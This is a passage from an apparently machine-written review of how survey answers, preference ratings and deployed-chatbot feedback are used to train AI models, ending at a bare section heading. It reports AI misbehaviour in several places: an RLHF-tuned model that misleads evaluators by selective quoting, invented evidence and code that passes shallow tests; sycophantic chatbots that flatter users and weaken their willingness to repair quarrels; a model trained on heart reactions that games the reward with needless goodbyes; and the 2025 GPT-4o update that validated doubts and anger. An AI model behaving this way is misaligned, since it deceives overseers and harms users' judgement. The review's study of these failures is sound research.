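Researchers also give questionnaires to ordinary language models to find out which opinions the models express, but the multiple-choice format can produce much of the result. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner showed this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), using questions from a US census survey. Many models favoured an option because of its position or letter, for instance choosing A too often. Once the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the answers were spread almost evenly among them.

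A model that answers survey questions at random can appear to share a group's views. If one group of Americans splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, the model's answers will look more like the first group's.

Paul Röttger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models gave different answers to a well-known political quiz when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. Suh and colleagues' later results show that wording matters even when the options stay the same. When they asked Llama 3 70B to "answer as if" it belonged to a group, its error on the Pew questions was 0.209, worse than giving every option the same probability. Stating the group in a question-and-answer format reduced the error to 0.138. Training on thousands of questions brought the error 0.044 below that, a smaller improvement than the 0.071 from changing the prompt.

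Training on polls improves the match between a model's answers and a group's, at least in the polls' own format. Suh and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters, but did not check whether the same model would express the group's views in a conversation, where it has to decide what to mention and how strongly to put it.

### Public consultations on a model's rules

The studies discussed so far use survey answers as a substitute for something else, usually behaviour. But when a developer wants to know what the public thinks a chatbot should do, survey answers may be exactly what they need. Someone might enjoy hearing only their own side of the abortion debate and still think that a chatbot used by millions should present both. Their clicks would show only the first preference.

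In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how it should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and left out those that divided the participants.

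About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the constitution written by Anthropic's staff. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each document. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

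In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from various countries rank several possible answers to prompts on which values differ, and explain their choices. It then used a model to rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI revised some passages and decided against other changes.

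Anthropic's participants voted on rules, but people may support a rule in the abstract and dislike its consequences. Similarly, Balagopalan and colleagues' participants found fewer violations when they judged whether a rule was broken than when they only described the features it banned. OpenAI's participants ranked actual replies, so they could react to the consequences. But someone at OpenAI still had to work out which general rule the rankings supported, a step that Anthropic's vote avoided.

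Taking such answers at face value also means assuming that people have thought about the question. Few have a settled view on how a chatbot should handle a request for legal advice, and Converse's work suggests that many will answer anyway. Voting on a one-line statement takes a few seconds. Giving participants background information, opposing arguments and time to discuss them would make the setting more artificial, but it would bring their answers closer to a considered judgement.

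A model trained on surveys can't replace the participants in a consultation, however accurate it becomes. Suh and colleagues recommend their model for work such as piloting questionnaires and deciding which groups to sample more heavily, not as a substitute for respondents. In Coyne's terms, a consultation has authority because the developer asked people and agreed to respect their decision. A correct forecast that 60% would support a rule is useful evidence about public opinion, but it lacks that authority because nobody has voted.

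## Experiments comparing the answers people prefer with the answers that help them

A developer that asks the public how a chatbot should behave wants to know people's preferences. Someone who asks a chatbot for help also wants a result, and the answer they like best may not produce it. In several experiments, participants said which answer they preferred or how good an answer was, and the researchers also measured an outcome, such as whether the participant solved a problem.

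### Choosing one plan and following another

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They built a website called Planorama, where 126 people worked through a pool of 300 mathematics and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans. Language models had written two plans for each question, with instructions to make them differ in detail, length and strategy and never to give away the answer.

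For each question, a participant went through three stages.

1. They read both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie.
2. The website gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had chosen.
3. They followed that plan one step at a time, using a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer.

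The researchers recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long it took. They collected 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 uses of a plan. Participants earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 who did best on accuracy and speed received another $50, so they had a reason to answer well.

The random assignment matters because skilled participants might have tended to choose short plans. If participants had followed the plans they chose, short plans would then have looked helpful even if they made no difference.

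Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two plans for a question go to equally skilled people, though, because only about seven people used each plan. Nor could one person try both plans, since they would know the answer the second time. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of tasks at the same time. The core of their model is

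P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering a particular question with a particular plan, and γ is how strongly the result depends on skill. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but it compares a person's skill with a task's difficulty instead of one answer with another.

Suppose γ is 1 and a question has difficulty 0 with plan A and 1 with plan B. A strong user with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of success with A and 50% with B. For a weak user with a skill of −1, the chances are 27% and 12%. If the strong user happens to get B and the weak user gets A, the worse plan, B, will probably look better. The model can correct for this because both users' answers to other questions show how skilled they are.

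A similar formula, which uses only correct answers, links skill and difficulty to the time taken. Since both plans are for the same question, any difference in β comes from the plans. The plan with the lower β counts as more helpful. The researchers reached the same main conclusions when they used simple averages of accuracy and time.

### How well preferences predicted success

The researchers then checked how often various signals picked out the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right half the time.

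| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that worked better for an AI agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Plan that a reward model scored higher (range of six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Users preferred the more helpful plan about 54% of the time overall. With 300 questions, guessing would do that well about one time in ten. The reward models were better at predicting which plan users would like, with 53% to 67% accuracy. A developer who tuned a model with the reward models' scores would therefore get plans that look more helpful, but would have little reason to expect them to be more helpful.

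No signal could have scored 100%, because the measure of helpfulness is noisy. Suppose two plans each give people a 70% chance of answering correctly. If seven people try each plan, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 19 percentage points between them. One plan will then count as more helpful, and nobody could have predicted which. Balepur and colleagues point out that the better plan in each pair produced clearly better results than the worse one, but sorting the plans by their results would create such a gap even if the two plans in every pair were identical.

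Another of their tests avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on deciding which plan was more helpful. Participants chose a plan and then received one at random, so some got their choice and others didn't. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. This result counts against the idea that people know what suits them personally even when the majority is wrong.

The choices contained little information about who would succeed. The test can't show whether this was because people chose badly or because most pairs of plans differed too little for the choice to matter.

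### Why some plans looked better than they were

Balepur and colleagues looked for patterns in the 129 questions, out of 300, on which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One mathematics question asked how many three-pointers per game a basketball player averaged if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each. The popular plan was to work out the total for all the games and divide at the end. The other was to divide 345 by 15 first and then do everything for a single game, which keeps the numbers small. Everyone who used the second plan was right first time, compared with 30% of those who used the popular one.

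For a trivia question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, which may have sounded more engaging. Five people searched for that phrase and got the page for "John Carter", which didn't help. This problem is almost impossible to see by reading the plan, because it depends on what the search tool returns.

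Users tended to choose plans with fewer and shorter steps, and for trivia they liked plans that repeated words from the question. Such surface features explained 12–14% of the variation in preferences. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for mathematics and about 5% for trivia, where shorter plans did help.

The researchers examined 100 failed attempts at following the least helpful plans. In most attempts, the steps were valid but the user or AI agent carried them out badly, so checking the plans for errors wouldn't have solved the problem.

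Participants in Planorama were asked which plan would help, not which they liked. They had good reason to want the right answer, and they were about to attempt the question themselves. A paid annotator who compares two plans for a stranger has less information to judge by, since the annotator usually tries neither.

GPT-4o was better than the users at picking helpful plans, by under seven percentage points in mathematics and less than one in trivia. Balepur and colleagues suggest that outsiders may judge with less bias, but these small differences are weak support for the idea.

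### Memory aids and convincing mistakes

Several of the same researchers had found a similar mismatch in 2024. They gave 45 students flashcards of difficult English words with memory aids written by a language model, such as a familiar phrase that sounds like the new word. The students said which aids they found helpful, and the software recorded how quickly they learned each word. The aids they rated highly were not always the ones that helped them learn. The researchers combined the students' opinions and learning speed into a single estimate of how effective each aid was, which they used to train the model.

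Ratings and results can also diverge during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. Some answers were to questions about a long text, and others were computer programs.

After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. Approval rose because people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The tuned model was better at defending its mistakes, for example by quoting selectively or making up evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people ran on them.

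In the earlier formula, r = u + b, the training had increased b, the extra score an answer gets for seeming right to someone in a hurry. Current models would get far more of these questions right, so there would be fewer chances for this kind of error. The same thing could still happen on tasks too hard for a person to check in the time available.

### What people say about their own choices

Developers could try to avoid such problems by asking people directly what they value in a model's help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether people can answer that accurately. They wrote 16 descriptions of emails that combined four features: urgency, the effort needed to write the email, the importance of the other person, and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of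 descriptions and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI write a draft of. They then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered to them.

The participants ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. Effort had the strongest relationship, with a correlation of 0.597 across the 16 emails. That means high-effort emails ranked about five and a half places higher than the others, on average, when the researchers ordered all 16 by how much people wanted help with them.

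Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. The average stated ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, where 1 is the most important. The averages would have been equal if, among the 50 participants, three who ranked urgency immediately above effort had swapped the two. Participants recognised that effort mattered but wrongly thought that urgency mattered as much.

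Even that is uncertain, because a correlation based on 16 emails is imprecise. Urgency may also have made people want help more with some emails and less with others. They seemed keener to have help with urgent emails when these were routine than when they were new, although this difference wasn't statistically reliable. These effects could cancel out on average while still mattering for each email.

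The mistake made little practical difference. A rule that weighted the four features by what people said predicted 57.7% of their choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

Memory may explain part of the mismatch. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave immediately after each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it in the survey at the end. A developer who wants to know why annotators preferred an answer should probably ask right after each choice.

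The choices in this study were also hypothetical, since nobody received a draft. The experiment compares two kinds of stated preference, so it can't show which emails people would really have handed over or whether the drafts would have been any good.

### Advice about a quarrel

Unlike Planorama, personal advice usually has no correct answers to check people's choices against. People may also prefer worse advice because it is pleasant to be told that you are right.

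In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments on this with 2,405 people. They studied a broad form of sycophancy in which a model approves of the user rather than of a particular claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model contradicts the user's claim but still flatters them.

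In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided the person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

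Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply or model relative to the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
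| Own past quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile. Such training can reach users, as it did with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The effects were smaller when participants discussed their own quarrels, so a researcher who had run only the imagined version would have overestimated the effect on people discussing their own lives by a factor of about two or three. This may be because people already have opinions about their own quarrels and know details that the model was not given. But the third experiment also used different quarrels, and a conversation instead of a single reply, so the realism of the setting may not be the cause.

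Cheng and colleagues also had people write to the other person in the quarrel, which is the closest the study comes to measuring behaviour. Of those who had heard from the disapproving source, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard from the sycophantic one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

No group received neutral advice or no advice, so the study can't show whether sycophantic advice made people less willing to apologise or disapproving advice made them more willing. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. An apology also isn't always the right outcome. The forum had judged the imagined quarrels, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones, and some participants may well have been in the right.

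### Neutral advice, warnings and ordinary chatbots

Hall and Hart, in a 2026 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, an article for Korean readers, reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

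People can feel that they have learned something without having learned it, and a long message may only mean that the writer was defending themselves. Still, the result suggests that a developer who asked "Did you enjoy this?" would get the opposite labels for the same conversations from one who asked "Did you learn from this?"

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks and compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. People normally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those using the sycophantic model than among those using the neutral one. The difference was linked to people feeling understood, not to their becoming more certain of their views.

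In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a dispute. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot but not how it influenced them. Annotators who have learned to recognise flattery might therefore rate it lower, which would improve the labels, but still be influenced by it.

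### Advice about thirty other decisions

The broadest experiment so far had different results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 tasks from economics and related fields. In one task, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In others, they estimated a tax bill, chose how much to save or said whether they supported a policy. Most tasks involved real payments. The researchers took the whole set from earlier work, so they couldn't favour tasks that suited a particular conclusion.

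Each participant did ten tasks. After reading about each task, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or sending a lot. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One behaved like an ordinary consumer product. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

If sycophancy makes people more extreme, a conversation should push people who lean in opposite directions further apart. The researchers measured the distance between the two groups' final choices in standard deviations, which let them average results across tasks with different scales.

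| | No conversation | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Distance between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet talking to it reduced the distance between the groups by about a fifth. Talking to the more sycophantic chatbot left the distance nearly unchanged. Of 249 specialist researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought that conversations with an ordinary chatbot would increase the distance.

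Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. Someone who wants to sign up for a lot of repetitive counting work may not have considered how tiring it is, and even a friendly chatbot might mention it. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

Participants also didn't prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance. That request counted for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so people had a small incentive to answer truthfully. All these differences are tiny, and whether people talked to GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o affected their ratings more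 than the extra sycophancy did.

In a smaller experiment, ratings differed greatly but behaviour barely changed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants talked to ChatGPT, talked to another participant, or received no advice.

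People found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, approving of the participant's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. With about 150 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out that the AI reduced donations by as much as £10.

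A possible reason is that both kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same amount, about £36. When the researchers put the decision to the model on its own, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it moved towards what the user seemed to want. A developer who tested the model's generosity with isolated questions would have learned little about the advice it gives.

### What could reconcile the results

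The studies' different comparisons explain part of their disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a model that disapproved of the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with an even more sycophantic one. Both findings about preferences could be correct if people dislike being contradicted but don't want more agreement than they already get.

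In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested that possibility with four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the model's feedback.

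Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Someone choosing by user ratings would therefore have picked the ordinary version over the accurate one, and would have had no clear reason to prefer it to a version that gave in almost every time.

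An AI grader that didn't know which version had given the feedback rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups. Each group had around 50 people, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. If there was no difference, the less popular version didn't help people write better either, at least with an email about noisy neighbours.

This suggests that training on people's ratings would make a blunt model more agreeable but might not make an already agreeable one much more so, though hard optimisation can exploit even a slight preference for one type of answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the slight preference was for less sycophantic answers.

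The studies' findings about influence are also more alike than their headlines suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to their initial leanings than the ordinary one did, by 0.18 standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues found that the more sycophantic source left people more convinced that they were right. Only Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that talked to no chatbot, which let them find that the ordinary chatbot's advice still moved people away from their initial leanings. An ordinary chatbot might do the same in a quarrel, but Cheng and colleagues couldn't have detected it with their design.

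The topics themselves may also differ. A chatbot can draw on useful information about tax and savings, but its only information about a quarrel is what one of the two people has told it, so it has fewer facts to balance its flattery. People also have more to lose by admitting that they treated a friend badly than by changing a forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when someone's identity or self-image is involved.

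Moral content alone doesn't seem to make the difference, because the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices about as much in moral tasks as in the others. But sharing $3 with a stranger is a moral decision that involves very little personal history. An experiment could test whether personal history makes the difference by giving the same participants both a money decision and a quarrel of their own, using the same chatbots and including a group that received no advice.

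*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference data and found that the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where the user had a point and agreement was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore remove some good advice as well as flattery.

### Outcomes that are hard to score

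A correct trivia answer is better than a wrong one, but the outcomes in the advice experiments are harder to interpret. Moving away from an initial leaning is an improvement if the leaning was a mistake. It may not be an improvement if someone wanted to give generously and was talked into giving less. In tasks without a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about their choices as a sign that the advice had been useful.

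Their own results give a reason to doubt that measure. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain than the ordinary one did, but it reduced their errors less on tasks with a correct answer. Training a model to increase users' confidence could therefore make its advice worse.

Many of the other outcomes are intentions or self-reports. People who say they will apologise may not, and people who say they would come back to a chatbot may forget about it. Research on payments and moral choices gives good reason to expect a gap between what people say and what they do, but it is not enough to predict the size of that gap for apologies.

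All these experiments also took place in arranged settings. Participants knew that researchers would read what they wrote, and most were paid. Conlon and Schwardmann gave a bonus to people whose conversations were engaged and on topic, which may have made them take the advice more seriously than they would at home. Naveed and Fain required people to ask for feedback at least twice. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, the quarrels were real but in the past, and participants had come for a study rather than for help.

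People sometimes follow advice that doesn't help them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a paper by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. Those conversations would have counted as successes if judged only by whether people acted on the advice.

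To find out whether advice about a quarrel helped, a researcher would have to ask some weeks later whether the two people were speaking again, preferably asking both of them. That takes longer than collecting a rating at the end of a chat, and many participants would drop out. The outcome would also depend on what the other person did, so the researcher would need many quarrels to detect the effect of the advice. Developers who want labels based on results, including labels that people give after seeing how an answer worked out, face the same difficulties.

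## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can collect judgements from the people who ask the questions. Someone who taps a thumbs-up button under a reply has a real problem, isn't paid to rate replies and will be affected by the result, so this feedback avoids several of the differences between labelling and ordinary use. It also costs the company very little. But users still rate a reply before finding out whether the advice was any good, and most don't rate replies at all.

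### Training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models on reactions to the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart emoji. They do this for about one reply in a thousand, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to keep using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it shows only a correlation, since people who already like the app may both give hearts and come back.

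Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They used a million examples and included extra hearted replies so that these made up 10% of the data instead of 0.1%. The reward model scored a hearted reply higher than one without a heart about 85% of the time.

It also predicted how whole models would do with users. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared their average scores with results from A/B tests, experiments that randomly give real users different versions of a product. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80, which is still high, to 0.99. None of these versions had been trained to get hearts, so the test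 couldn't show whether the scores would stay reliable for a model trained to raise them.

Next, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score learned from annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a safety score. In an A/B test, users sent each model at least a million prompts.

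| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The share of replies that received a heart rose by 9.7% and 28% in relative terms, or about 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points. The larger increase is about one extra heart per 3,600 replies. Even if giving hearts caused people to come back, the link between hearts and second-week use implies that an increase of this size would raise the odds of their returning by only about 0.02%.

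The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one is less certain. Han and colleagues calculated its statistical significance as though every prompt came from a different person, but they assigned users to models, and one user can send many prompts. If some users give hearts much more readily than others, the real uncertainty is larger than they calculated. A 17% increase in the variance would be enough to make the 9.7% result no longer significant at the usual threshold.

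Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for these scores because only the differences between them matter. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, and it is measured by annotators' standards, which the project set out to replace with users' own. One could defend the use of hearts by arguing that users want something different from what annotators think they want, but that argument is harder to make for the model's new tendency to end conversations.

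### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Both models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their replies stayed about the same length. They also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The model with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, and Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as the typical phrase. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model answered each message with another farewell.

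The habit came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. A successful conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two occur together, so optimisation rewarded goodbyes as if they caused hearts.

Hearts come from separate conversations, so a reward model trained on them can learn to give high scores to replies that resemble those sent to grateful users. Preference comparisons offer some protection against this mistake because both answers respond to the same prompt, so a user's good mood can't explain why one beat the other.

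Han and colleagues tested whether it matters that the data aren't paired. They took a public set of preference comparisons, randomly deleted one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy in predicting people's choices was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. But deleting answers at random also ensured that good and bad answers came from the same mixture of conversations. In real use, answers that get hearts come from a different mixture of conversations than answers that don't, so the test left out the problem that produced the goodbyes.

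The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Removing unsafe examples from the training data helped only a little. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The helpfulness and safety scores did not prevent the goodbyes, perhaps because each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye in answer to one of the prompts used for hearts could then raise the hearts score without lowering the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness, but they did not try this.

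### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with a model trained partly on users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

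Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the episode once they were combined. That is more cautious than the usual account, in which people blame the reward alone.

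OpenAI says the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The company has not published an experiment that adds or removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

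Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

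The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same information as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and how much people use the product. If people's immediate reactions favour agreeable replies, a model trained on those reactions will tend to do well in a test that measures them. The testers' job was instead to judge the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

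### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using it.

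OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without describing the change. The company was also working on ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful in the long term, beyond whether people like an answer in the moment. It still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. That sign is ambiguous, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to a source that flattered them.

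Later reporting suggests that users' choices had been important to GPT-4o more generally. Notes by ziyunli quote a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, on a method called "local user preference optimization". People involved in the training told the newspaper that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were popular but did little better on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. We would expect this if most users choose by tone or can't tell which of two scientific answers is correct.

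### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

Hearts and thumbs show which replies people like, but not whether those replies are good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between the two in conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They defined three ways a conversation could harm a user's judgement.

- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a baseless suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
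- It could replace the user's values, as when someone lets the chatbot decide whether they are a good person.
- It could lead to actions that don't reflect what the user cares about, such as sending a partner a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. They first examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

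The ratings come from a separate collection of 563,612 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. This was true across subject areas, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

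Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

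Changes over time could also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. More of those conversations therefore come from months when ratings were higher overall. Combining the months would make users appear to like distortion even if they were indifferent to it within each month. This could account for a difference of up to about four percentage points. Sharma and colleagues do not report a comparison within months.

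A thumbs-up for such a conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who asks for help wording a difficult message may send it, be glad they did, and have good reason to rate the chatbot highly. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers looked separately at conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This contrast is partly due to the definitions. For actions and values, the signs included expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it poorly. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know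 it, so they don't rate the conversation lower for it.

### A preference model given the same choice

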